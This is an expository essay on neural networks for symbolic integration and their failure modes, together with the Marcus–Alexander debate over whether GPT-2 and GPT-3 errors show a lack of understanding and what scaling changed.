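Backward generation starts with the answer. The program writes a formula such as x tan² x and differentiates it, which gives (2x/cos² x + tan x) tan x. The derivative becomes the problem, and the original formula becomes the answer. The method is fast and always works, but it is very unlikely to produce some simple problems. The integral of x³ sin x, for example, has 15 operations, and a random generator would almost never write exactly that formula.

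The third method uses integration by parts, a standard rule of calculus. If F and G are functions with derivatives f and g, then

∫ Fg = FG − ∫ fG

Suppose F is x and G is sin x, so their derivatives, f and g, are 1 and cos x. If the program already has the integral of fG, or sin x, it can work out that the integral of Fg, or x cos x, is x sin x + cos x.

| Method | Training pairs | Average problem | Average answer |
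|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 19 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Backward | 40 million | 70 tokens | 21 tokens |
| By parts | 20 million | 18 tokens | 26 tokens |

Forward generation tends to produce short problems with long answers, and backward generation does the opposite. Much of the later criticism concerns this difference.

### The comparison with Mathematica

Lample and Charton compared their network with commercial software on 500 backward-generated integrals. They also tested the network on differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives, and trained it for these on other sets of generated pairs. A second-order equation, such as y″ − y = 0, involves the derivative of the derivative.

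| System | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 candidate | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Transformer, 10 candidates | 99.6% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| Transformer, 50 candidates | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| Mathematica, 30-second limit | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |

Two other commercial systems, Maple and Matlab, solved 67.4% and 65.2% of the integrals. The time limit had little effect on Mathematica's score, which rose only to 84.6% with three minutes per problem. The network usually took less than a second.

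With 10 or 50 candidates, a problem counted as solved if SymPy, checking by differentiation, found any candidate correct. The figures in those rows therefore measure the network and the checker together. This hardly matters for integrals, because the network was well ahead of Mathematica with a single candidate. For second-order equations, it reverses the result. With a single candidate, the network solved 40.8%, about 21 percentage points less than Mathematica, and it beat Mathematica only when SymPy could pick the right answer from a longer list.

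One of the integrals that Mathematica and Matlab missed was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1)

The answer is the inverse sine of 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². The long expression under the root equals 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and Mathematica found the integral once the researchers wrote it that way. So a program that follows exact rules can also depend on how a problem is written.

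### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work within weeks in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019). He called it an impressive accomplishment but considered the claim that the model outperformed Mathematica "very much overstated".

The main objection was that every test integral in the comparison came from backward generation, so most were long problems with short answers. For example, differentiating sin(sin(sin(sin x))) gives a product of four cosines, three of which contain further sines. Davis argued that very long formulas with much shorter integrals are a special class that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prioritize. The network might also have learned accidental features of the generator. A program that differentiates nested functions probably writes the factors in a fixed order, and nobody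 had tested the network with the factors rearranged.

Mathematica can also use special functions, which have standard names but can't be built from ordinary ones such as powers, logarithms and sines. For example, it can integrate log(1 − x)/x using the dilogarithm. The network was trained without special functions, so it couldn't write such an answer. Davis thought this made the comparison on differential equations especially unfair, because Mathematica was searching a much larger space of possible solutions, while the tests included only problems that could be solved without special functions.

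The tests also left out problems that need simplifying first. Davis gave the example of integrating

sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ))

This problem looks difficult, but the answer is just x, because sin² + cos² of the same quantity is always 1. Backward generation couldn't produce it, because the program simplified each derivative before storing it. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify problems before passing them to the network, so it could not have solved such problems. Davis thought adding a simplifier would easily fix that, but it would make the system depend even more on conventional software.

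The network already depended a good deal on symbolic software. SymPy produced the answers for forward generation, simplified the training formulas and checked the network's output. The network could have been trained without a program that can integrate, though, because backward generation and integration by parts need only software that can differentiate and simplify. Davis saw no reason to expect networks to replace symbolic systems in the foreseeable future.

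The network also handled only functions of x. Davis was nearly certain that it could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), a standard calculus exercise in which a is an unspecified constant. The network also always gave an answer, even to a problem with no solution in ordinary functions. Davis proposed the narrower claim that the network beats Mathematica and Matlab on enormously complex functions of x whose integrals are much shorter and contain only small whole numbers.

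### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

The strongest support for the objection about the test set comes from Lample and Charton's own paper. They trained separate networks on different mixtures of data and tested each on all three kinds of problem. These are the scores with 50 candidates:

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
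| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The network trained only on backward data was almost perfect on new backward problems, but solved 27.5% of forward ones. It failed on simple functions like x⁵ sin x. In its training data the integral was usually shorter than the problem, so it learned to produce short answers, but forward problems usually have long ones.

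Lample and Charton regarded this as a correctable fault in the data. The last row supports their view, since training on all three kinds of problem raised the score on forward problems from 27.5% to 94.3%. But the network did well on forward problems only after training on them or on similar ones, and a user's problem might resemble none of the three kinds.

In the same paper, SymPy solved only about 30% of the backward problems. It should score 100% on the forward problems, because that set contains only problems it has already solved. The network trained on all three kinds of problem solved 89.1% of the forward ones when allowed one candidate answer per problem. So which system scores higher depends on which generator produced the test problems.

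The researchers had a second argument. A network trained only on problems that SymPy could integrate still solved some that SymPy could not. One was

x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1

The integral is x² tan x + x. Neither of the first two terms of the integrand has an integral in ordinary functions on its own, so a program that integrates the sum term by term will get stuck. The network had to produce an answer for the whole expression. It could therefore sometimes go beyond the software that generated its training data, but on backward problems as a whole this network scored 17.2%, well below SymPy's 30%.

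Lample and Charton also argued that their network could not have achieved these scores by memorization, since tens of millions of training examples are a tiny fraction of 10³⁴ possible formulas. The network could not have stored every formula, but a new test problem can still be very close to a training problem. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports that a later analysis found that up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training expression only by a constant or a sign. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) describes how to look for such pairs by replacing every coefficient with the same symbol and seeing which problems become identical.

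This overlap would not matter if the network had learned rules that work for any constant. A tester has to change the constants to find out whether it did.

### Changing the coefficients

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) did this with the version of Lample and Charton's published network that was trained on all three kinds of data. With ten candidates, the network solved more than 95% of each original test set.

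The researchers measured failure with Fail@k, the share of problems for which none of the network's top k candidates is correct. Fail@1 is the error rate of the first answer. They counted an answer as correct if SymPy timed out while checking it. This favors the network, although SymPy may also have failed to recognize some correct answers.

They began with simple functions and varied the coefficients between 1 and 100, a range that included 99.4% of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the network's training data.

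| Function | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k·x | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k·ln(mx) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k·x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| k·exp(mx) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| k·sin(mx) | 29.7% | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| k·cos(mx) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| k·tan(mx) | 24.2% | 17.4% | 13.9% |

A first-year calculus student could solve most of these, and a computer algebra system would do so immediately. The network had no trouble with k·x, where it only has to halve k, or with k·ln(mx), where it can copy both coefficients into a fixed pattern. The others require dividing a coefficient by another number, such as k by 43 when integrating k·x⁴². The network did this correctly for 26x⁴², but its first answer for 88x⁴² was 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³.

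Difficulty with division doesn't fully explain the network's errors. The integral of 17 cos(83x) is (17/83) sin(83x). Because 17 and 83 have no common factor, the network only had to write one over the other, but its first answer was (1/17) sin(83x). This answer had the right general form, a sine of 83x, but the wrong coefficient.

Welleck and colleagues also slightly changed problems from the original validation set that the network had solved. When they multiplied a problem by a whole number, the network's first answer was wrong in 16.3% of cases. This should be among the easiest changes to handle, since the integral is multiplied by the same number. After they added eˣ, which is its own integral, only 3.3% of first answers were wrong.

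### Sums, longer problems and larger numbers

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so anyone who can integrate two functions can integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues collected functions that the network had integrated correctly and added them together. One group was powers of x, with exponents such as 209 or 1/606, another was the simple functions with coefficients, and a third came from the validation set. Each cell lists Fail@1, then Fail@50.

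| Functions added | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of x | 84.9%, 70.8% | 99.5%, 91.3% | 99.8%, 86.2% |
| Simple functions with coefficients | 29.2%, 8.6% | 61.0%, 23.8% | 60.0%, 23.1% |
| Validation problems | 15.0%, 6.8% | 43.6%, 21.5% | 79.2%, 52.5% |

The network integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly. For x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, its first answer was x²⁰⁵/205, which has the wrong exponent and only one term.

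The results for powers are the most striking, but they exaggerate the problem with sums because the exponents ran up to 1,000 and numbers above 100 were rare in training. The validation problems are a fairer test. Their terms came from the kind of data the network was trained on, and the researchers used only short terms to avoid unusually long sums. The first answer was still wrong for 15% of sums of two terms and 79% of sums of four. Davis had pointed out in 2019 that the generators would never add a typical forward problem to a typical backward one, so neither the training nor the tests covered such sums.

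A short program could prevent many of these failures by splitting a sum and giving the network one term at a time. That would work for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ but not for the expression with tan x that SymPy missed, where the terms have to stay together, so the program would need to try both the whole sum and the separate terms.

Longer problems were harder too. The training formulas had at most 15 operations. When Welleck and colleagues raised the limit in the same generator, Fail@1 rose from 1.6% with the limit at 15 to 10.7% at 20, 37.1% at 30 and 59.2% at 35. With larger coefficients, the network still integrated some of the simple functions well, but its failure rate on others approached 100%.

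### An automatic search for failures

The researchers chose all of these tests by hand, so they could find only the weaknesses they had thought of. They therefore wrote a program called SAGGA that searches for failures by imitating evolution:

1. Start with a few simple problems, such as x + 1.
2. Change each one at random many times, for example by replacing a number or adding a term.
3. Give the new problems to the network and score them. A problem scores zero if the network solves it. Otherwise, shorter problems usually score higher, because people can understand them more easily.
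4. Save the highest-scoring problems.
5. Sort the new problems into groups of similar ones, take the best from each group, and go back to step 2.

The grouping keeps the search from returning a thousand versions of one failure. Some of the failures were very close to problems that the network had solved:

| Solved | Failed | First answer to the failed problem, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| −103 | −104 | −48x − 625 |
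| 13 cos(18x) | 13 cos(19x) | sin(19x) |
| 30ˣ | 119ˣ | 119ˣ⁻¹ |

The first row is the most surprising. The integral of any constant k is kx, so the answer for −104 is −104x. The network instead produced x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625, so it wasn't applying the general rule here, even if it had learned it.

SAGGA keeps only failures, so the length of its list doesn't measure how often the network fails. But in most experiments the search collected 1,000 failures in only three or four rounds, which suggests they were not hard to find. Some were unfair tests of integration, because the correct answers involved special functions the network had never seen. On 1/(x⁴⁸(3x + 2)⁴⁹), the network failed in a different way, by generating tokens without ever finishing.

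### Ranking a right answer and finding one

Failure rates are high for both k·x⁴² and sums of powers when only the first answer counts, but the results differ a great deal further down the list of answers.

For k·x⁴², the network's top 50 candidates always included the correct integral, but in 45.5% of cases the network ranked a wrong one above it. A checker can fix all of these ranking errors by testing the candidates in turn. For sums of two powers, none of the top 50 was right in 70.8% of cases, and there a checker can only reject the whole list.

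Beam search doesn't examine every possible answer, so it might have missed a correct one that the network gave a high probability. Welleck and colleagues tested this on forward problems where the first answer was wrong. In 91.6% of cases, the network gave the known correct answer a lower probability than the wrong one, so even a perfect search for the most probable answer would have got those problems wrong.

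They then extended the list to 500 candidates for k·exp(mx). The failure rate fell from about 30% when only the first answer counted to about 3% when any of the 500 could count. But the correct answers were often near the bottom of the list. When the list contained a correct answer, the top candidate's probability averaged 92% and the last candidate's about 0.00035%. When no candidate was right, the top one still averaged 94%. A user could not have told a right answer from a wrong one by these probabilities, although GPT-2's probabilities were a decent guide to its best trivia answers.

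This is also why the method of producing candidates matters. When the researchers sampled 500 answers at random, they got only 14 different ones, because the network kept repeating its most probable answers. An answer with a probability of 0.00035% has less than a 0.2% chance of appearing at least once in 500 random samples. Beam search never returns the same candidate twice, so it reaches much less probable answers.

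### Symbolic integration in 2025 and 2026

Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021) soon improved on the original scores in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, reporting 98.80% correct for a single model and 99.79% for a combination of several. But Lample and Charton's network had also scored close to 100% on ordinary test sets and still failed on −104, so a higher score on such tests is little evidence that a model lacks that weakness.

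Much of the later work uses networks to guide a computer algebra system instead of replacing it. Shafiq and colleagues describe several examples. Maple has 12 integration methods and normally tries them in a fixed order until one works. Barket and colleagues trained a network to choose the method that would give the shortest answer. Sharma and colleagues trained another to suggest the next step of a worked solution in SymPy, which then needed about a sixth as many steps. In both cases the software still does the mathematics, so a bad suggestion can waste time or lead to a clumsy answer, but not a false one.

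General language models also learned to integrate. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) improved small models by having them practice on easier versions of hard problems. Each model wrote the easier versions itself, and a program rewarded it when its answer agreed with a numerical calculation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 1% to 82% on 100 university-level integrals. It started so low because the researchers had picked problems that Llama could not solve before this training and that a larger model, GPT-4o, could. Training on the original ten practice problems without easier versions failed completely.

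The models were not very good at judging which problems are easier. In one of the paper's examples, the original problem is to integrate (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), and the first "simpler" version is x²/(x⁴ + 1). The original is easier, because it reduces to 1/(x² + 1), a textbook integral. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that the generated problems often missed the intended difficulty. The method worked anyway, perhaps because it produced thousands of problems, many of them at a useful level.

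They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for the 20-question qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Its score rose from 50% to 73%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o and 80% for OpenAI's o1. Most students, who have 20 minutes for the exam, score between 15% and 30%. The researchers then let the model practice on variations of each question it had missed, which raised the score to 90%. In this last stage, they counted a question as solved if the numerical checker identified a correct answer at any point during practice. The paper points out that o1 had no such help, so 73% is the fairer figure to compare with o1's 80%.

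The closest modern equivalent of Welleck and colleagues' tests is *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark from the Technion in Israel. It starts with 100 problems in symbolic mathematics, 30 of them integrals, and alters them to make 35,368. Some versions add letters for unspecified constants, so the integral of x²eˣ might become that of x²e^(Fx). Others have numbers in place of the letters. A third kind, very close to the test that Davis had proposed, includes complicated expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). Each model had one try per problem, and the scores below are for models not using code.

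| System | Original problems | Letters added | Numbers added | Expressions equal to 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 84.7% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 78.8% | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 9.3% |
| SymPy | 100% | 56.7% | 65.2% | 21.9% |

SymPy's perfect score on the original problems means little, because the researchers had used computer algebra to validate them. It did worse than the three best language models on all three kinds of altered problem, and much worse on those with disguised 1s, which Davis had expected rule-based systems to remove easily. SymPy is only one such system, and these scores cover limits, series and differential equations as well as integrals. Still, the language models' lead is a large change from 2019, when Lample and Charton's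 network could not have solved such problems.

The best models still showed some of the older weakness. Their scores fell by about 10 to 23 percentage points on altered problems, although the researchers had tried to keep the solution methods the same. Memorizing the original problems would not have helped much. When Shalyt and colleagues put the original question and its answer in the prompt, three models improved by only 2 to 7 points on a selection of harder variations.

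Access to Python more than doubled GPT-4o's score on the whole benchmark, from 16.8% to 35.3%. It did not help the strongest models, and o4-mini's score fell from 78.1% to 76.1%. The researchers suggest that the problems these models still missed were usually too hard for a simple call to SymPy. Neither GPT-4o nor Mathematica could solve one integral alone, but Mathematica solved it after GPT-4o rewrote it with a substitution. The results include no models released in 2026, which are considerably stronger at mathematics.

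## What the failures were taken to show about language models

GPT-2's mistakes became evidence in a dispute about whether predicting text could ever lead to intelligence. Gary Marcus, whose prompts about trophies and home towns had exposed many of them, thought they counted against the whole approach. Scott Alexander, who had played chess against GPT-2, expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Both sides often ran three claims together:

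- GPT-2 was unreliable.
- Its unreliability showed that it did not understand what it wrote.
- Larger models of the same kind would stay unreliable.

Hardly anyone disputed that GPT-2 was unreliable, but concluding from this that it lacked understanding requires an argument. A small child understands a good deal despite being unreliable, and a pocket calculator is reliable without understanding anything. Extending conclusions about GPT-2 to its successors also requires an argument.

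### Marcus's argument

Marcus's January 2020 essay in The Gradient treated GPT-2 as a test of the old dispute between empiricism and nativism. Empiricists such as John Locke held that people get nearly all their knowledge from experience. Nativists, who include Noam Chomsky and Marcus himself, hold that the mind starts with built-in structure, such as a grammar or basic concepts of objects, space and time. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and had almost no built-in knowledge, so if it had come to understand language, that would have counted against nativism.

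Marcus granted that GPT-2 was fluent, usually kept to its topic and characters, and coped well with typing errors. The case against it went roughly like this:

1. Understanding a text means interpreting it: working out who did what to whom, where, when and why.
2. Predicting the next word is only part of that. Knowing that a number comes next is different from keeping track of the trophies.
3. A system that represented meaning reliably would give stable answers. GPT-2's answers changed with the wording and from one try to the next, so it had no such representation.
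4. Fluent prose makes people see understanding anyway, so their impressions are no defense of GPT-2.
5. GPT-2 had enormous amounts of data and computing power, so its failure counts against the approach and not just against one model.

Marcus concluded that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches". Within weeks, he proposed a hybrid approach in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) that would combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of how the world works.

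Changing answers are weaker evidence than they seem that a model doesn't grasp meaning, because sampling produces variation by design. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, at least one of three sampled answers would be wrong 27% of the time. Variation shows that the model has spread its probability over several answers, but a tester has to take many samples or read the probabilities directly to find out how widely. Answers that change with the wording of the question are better evidence, since this can happen even under greedy decoding.

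The tendency to see understanding in fluent output is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 chatbot that imitated a therapist mostly by matching keywords. If a user mentioned a wife, ELIZA responded with a question about relationships. The effect is a good reason to distrust an enjoyable conversation with GPT-2, but it is a mistake people make and doesn't show what happens inside a network. Marcus went further and wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA and just had a larger database. Hanna and colleagues later found a circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 that does more than match keywords, which doesn't fit Marcus's comparison.

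The essay gives one overall score for GPT-2, about 20.6%, from a pilot benchmark that Marcus introduced in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The score supports the claim that GPT-2 was unreliable, but it is hard to conclude much more from it because the essay doesn't give the number of questions, a human score or the score for guessing. If the questions were multiple-choice with five options, 20.6% would be about what guessing would score, but it would be well above chance if GPT-2 had to write the answers itself.

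### Would perfect prediction be understanding?

Marcus was partly answering Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have "the equivalent of understanding". Marcus replied that people often understand words they did not predict. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but still understood him.

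The example shows that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction. Sutskever had claimed the converse, that perfect prediction would require understanding. Neither an audience that predicts badly nor GPT-2, whose predictions were far from perfect, is a counterexample to his claim.

A 2026 blog post, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, restates Sutskever's argument using the case notes of a bat farmer with a cough. A weak model can guess that a fever comes next because "cough" and "fever" often appear together. The post argues that to keep improving, a network eventually has to encode something about the disease. This happened in one small domain, when Karvonen's chess model learned to track the board from game records alone. But no particular model size or training text guarantees it. The BERT models that completed "Birds cannot" with "fly" were also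 trained on prediction, and they had not learned how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

Even an ideal text predictor would sometimes repeat common mistakes, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, however well it represented the facts. This is another reason to distinguish unreliability from lack of understanding.

Alexander saw GPT-2 as a general pattern learner. In 2022 he set out this view in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, which argues that the brain also starts by predicting patterns and builds up layers of abstraction until some resemble formal logic. On this view, modeling the world is a very deep kind of pattern matching, and a larger network has more room for it. Marcus thinks modeling the world is a separate ability that engineers will have to build in. Alexander put his confidence at close to 50-50 and mainly objected that Marcus treated the question as settled.

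His argument from size was rough. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. His figure for the human brain, which he called the "irresponsible answer", was 100 trillion. By that count, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned somewhat better. Nobody knows how to compare parameters with brain cells, so the argument can't show that a brain-sized model would match a person, but it does show that GPT-2's failures were weak evidence about much larger models.

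### The same prompts on GPT-3

Alexander's first contribution to the exchange, *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), tested a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, using the same wording.

| Prompt | Newer GPT-3's answer | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies and another | Three | Right |
| One cookie on each of four plates | Four | Right |
| Keys left in a pub | In my purse | Wrong |
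| All the water leaves a broken bottle | A third of a liter remains | Wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid | You will probably die | Right |
| Dropping an anvil on a foot | The foot will bleed | Unclear |
| Grew up in Mykonos | Greek | Right |
| Grew up in Trenton | Spanish | Unclear |
| Grew up in Hamburg | German, "but I am not a native speaker" | Right |

That makes between five and seven right out of nine. The Hamburg verdict is generous, because people who grow up in Hamburg are usually native speakers. Alexander also tried a similar example for each prompt, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own sentences to the training data, and reported that the model handled those as well.

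Next, Alexander gave the newer model six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Marcus and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had reviewed the calculus network, had published them in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. The newer model got four right, and Alexander gave it half a point for a fifth. He concluded that each model's failures tend to disappear within a year or two. He stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since a programmer could fix one of ELIZA's sillier habits and ELIZA 2.0 would still have no real intelligence.

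Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the failures, and Marcus passed on this objection in his reply. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time. It will fail about 50 out of 100 questions, and if the same model is given those 50 again, it will get about 25 right. It will seem to have fixed half its mistakes, even though it hasn't changed. It would also get about 25 of the other 50 wrong on a second try, but nobody retests those.

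If GPT-2's 20.6% success rate on the pilot benchmark had applied to each of the nine older prompts, the model would have had only about a 2% chance of getting five or more right on a second run, so luck is a poor explanation of the first result. Luck explains the second result much better, because a model with a success rate of one half gets at least four out of six right about a third of the time.

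The second result also may not show an effect of scale. Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had further trained on people's judgments of its answers. The largest InstructGPT model OpenAI had described was the same size as the original GPT-3, so any improvement may have come from this training instead.

### The 157 tests

Marcus and Davis published all their GPT-3 tests online, so readers can check where the six prompts came from. Because OpenAI had not given them access, Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance with an account, ran the tests for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 results, which Marcus and Davis graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

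Marcus and Davis call these numbers "essentially meaningless", and they are right. They designed the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt without recording it. Suppose they drafted 200 prompts and dropped 117, leaving the 83 or so they published results for. If GPT-3 would have handled all the dropped prompts, its success rate on the full 200 would have been about 77%, compared with 45% on the published list. The screening made GPT-3 look worse by removing easy questions. Selection also affected Tom Standage's interview in *The Economist*, which made GPT-2 look better by leaving out weak answers. Marcus and Davis, however, stated their method at the top of the page.

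Most prompts were run twice, once at temperature zero (greedy decoding) and once with random sampling, and the results often differed. In one story, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 placed the birth in Barcelona at temperature zero and in Tokyo with random sampling.

In 2020, GPT-3 had already succeeded once on two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed, but the magazine article printed the failures. When a table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3's answer at temperature zero was to saw a door in half, but its sampled answer was to take the table apart. When the prompt was about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the temperature-zero answer was sensible, but the sampled one changed the subject to the Cremation Association of North America. GPT-3 treated grape juice as dangerous under both settings, so the newer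 model's harmless ending to that story looks more like a real improvement.

The grading was also strict for unfinished stories. In one, a diner with no spoon asks a neighbor to share one. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but a novelist might well have written it.

### Marcus's replies

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, answered Alexander the same month. He accepted that the chance of a right answer had gone up from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw "zero qualitative change". He gave several reasons:

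- Individual prompts had improved, but the general problems had not gone away. The models still failed at physical and social reasoning and at keeping track of objects and people.
- OpenAI might have trained on the published prompts. Nobody outside could check, because the training data was secret.
- When Davis reran the full set of questions from the magazine article, the newer model gave fewer absurd answers and got some old ones right, but it also failed some that the earlier version had passed.
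- New failures were easy to find. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt had just become popular as a way to improve GPT-3's reasoning. Davis broke it on the first try by asking when a dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and answered nine months.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Their predictions were compatible, since Alexander expected particular errors to disappear and Marcus expected some errors to remain. Marcus also made a clearer forecast in the reply than in the 2020 essay, where the claim was only that the approach had failed "so far". He now wrote that he would be very surprised if GPT-4 were reliable, and that a large transformer would not acquire a theory of the world by itself.

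### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows about a language (competence) from what the speaker says on a particular occasion (performance). A tired person may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar, and a tourist may pronounce a memorized phrase perfectly without knowing the language. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from a single output what a language model knows.

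| Output | Possible explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Poor prompt | One rewording that gives nothing away raises accuracy on many questions |
| Wrong | Unlucky sample | The right answer is common over many tries |
| Wrong | Missing ability | Accuracy stays low over many tries, wordings and solved examples |
| Right | Memorized text | The question and answer are in the training data, and accuracy falls on new questions of the same kind |
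| Right | Association | The answer stays the same after a change that should make it wrong |
| Right | Real ability | Accuracy holds up on new questions, and editing the network's internal record of the problem changes the answer accordingly |

Alexander argued that some of GPT-3's remaining errors were faults in the prompts. Someone who writes that their keys are "now" somewhere usually means that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 correctly answered that they were in the bar. He also reworded the Trenton prompt to ask for a person's most likely first language, and GPT-3 answered English. The keys test is fairly convincing. The Trenton test is less so, because a model that always answered "English" would also pass. To rule that out, he would have needed to try the new wording on Mykonos and Hamburg too.

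People also fail simple reasoning questions. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, while GPT-3 scored 63%. He also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a particular German city had any. One replied that a large city should have some. The peasant could presumably reason, but did not treat the question as an exercise in logic. These comparisons weaken the argument that a silly answer shows a missing ability, but they don't show that GPT-3 had the ability, since two systems can give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

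The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid all the blunders. Even if they did, he argued, it would not show that human language works the way GPT does, or that the models were approaching general intelligence. So a high score can refute a forecast that models will keep failing without settling whether they understand. Alexander returned to this question in 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, arguing that people are predictors in the same sense as AI systems, except that they predict sense data instead of text. If he is right, we can't infer what a model can or can't understand from the fact that it is a next-token predictor.

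### The image bet

Alexander made one bet, for $100, with a commenter called Vitor who thought that AI image generators lacked a real model of the world. It covered five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image generator given ten tries at each prompt got at least three of the five right in every detail.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes how image models improved on the five prompts in a bet. In June 2022 the best model got none of them right, and it tended to put lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander claimed victory that September, but independent evaluators accepted the images for only one prompt. They accepted two in January 2024. In June 2025 GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, although the bet allowed ten tries per prompt.

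Alexander took the result as support for his view that AI moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, with no fundamental break between pattern matching and understanding. He also reported that GPT-4o could not quite produce an image with a fox wearing lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

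New prompts are the right way to test for memorization, but this one also asked for more at once. A model that drew each character correctly 80% of the time would get all five right in only about a third of its pictures, and would fail four times in a row about 20% of the time. GPT-4o got three of the five wrong on its first attempt, so its rate per character was probably below 80%. Neither blogger chose prompts at random from a fixed set, so neither measured how often the model fails in general.

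*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated some of Marcus and Davis's older image tests in July of that year and also found mixed results. ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with no bridge, which it had failed to do in all three attempts in November 2024. But when asked for a coffee cup full of holes, it still drew one that held coffee.

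### How the forecast about scale turned out

Marcus's examples from 2020 are no longer difficult for language models. The clearest evidence that scale helped is that accuracy on two-digit addition rose steeply across the eight sizes of GPT-3, which shared one design and training method. Llama 3 later learned to do simple sums reliably from text prediction alone. It had more and better data than GPT-2, but not the separate reasoning system that Marcus thought necessary.

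Developers have changed how they train the leading systems, as well as making them larger. When Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, developers were already using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. A critic replied that month, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, that these reasoning models are still language models with extra training. Both descriptions are accurate. Alexander's 2022 forecasts had allowed for something like this. He gave a 66% chance that general intelligence would arrive without anyone deliberately adding the kind of symbolic system Marcus favors, but only a 40% chance that it would need no new paradigm.

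In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians found the 166-page proof very hard to learn from. That complaint is about the proof's style, and is very different from the basic errors of GPT-2-era models, such as adding one trophy to two and getting five.

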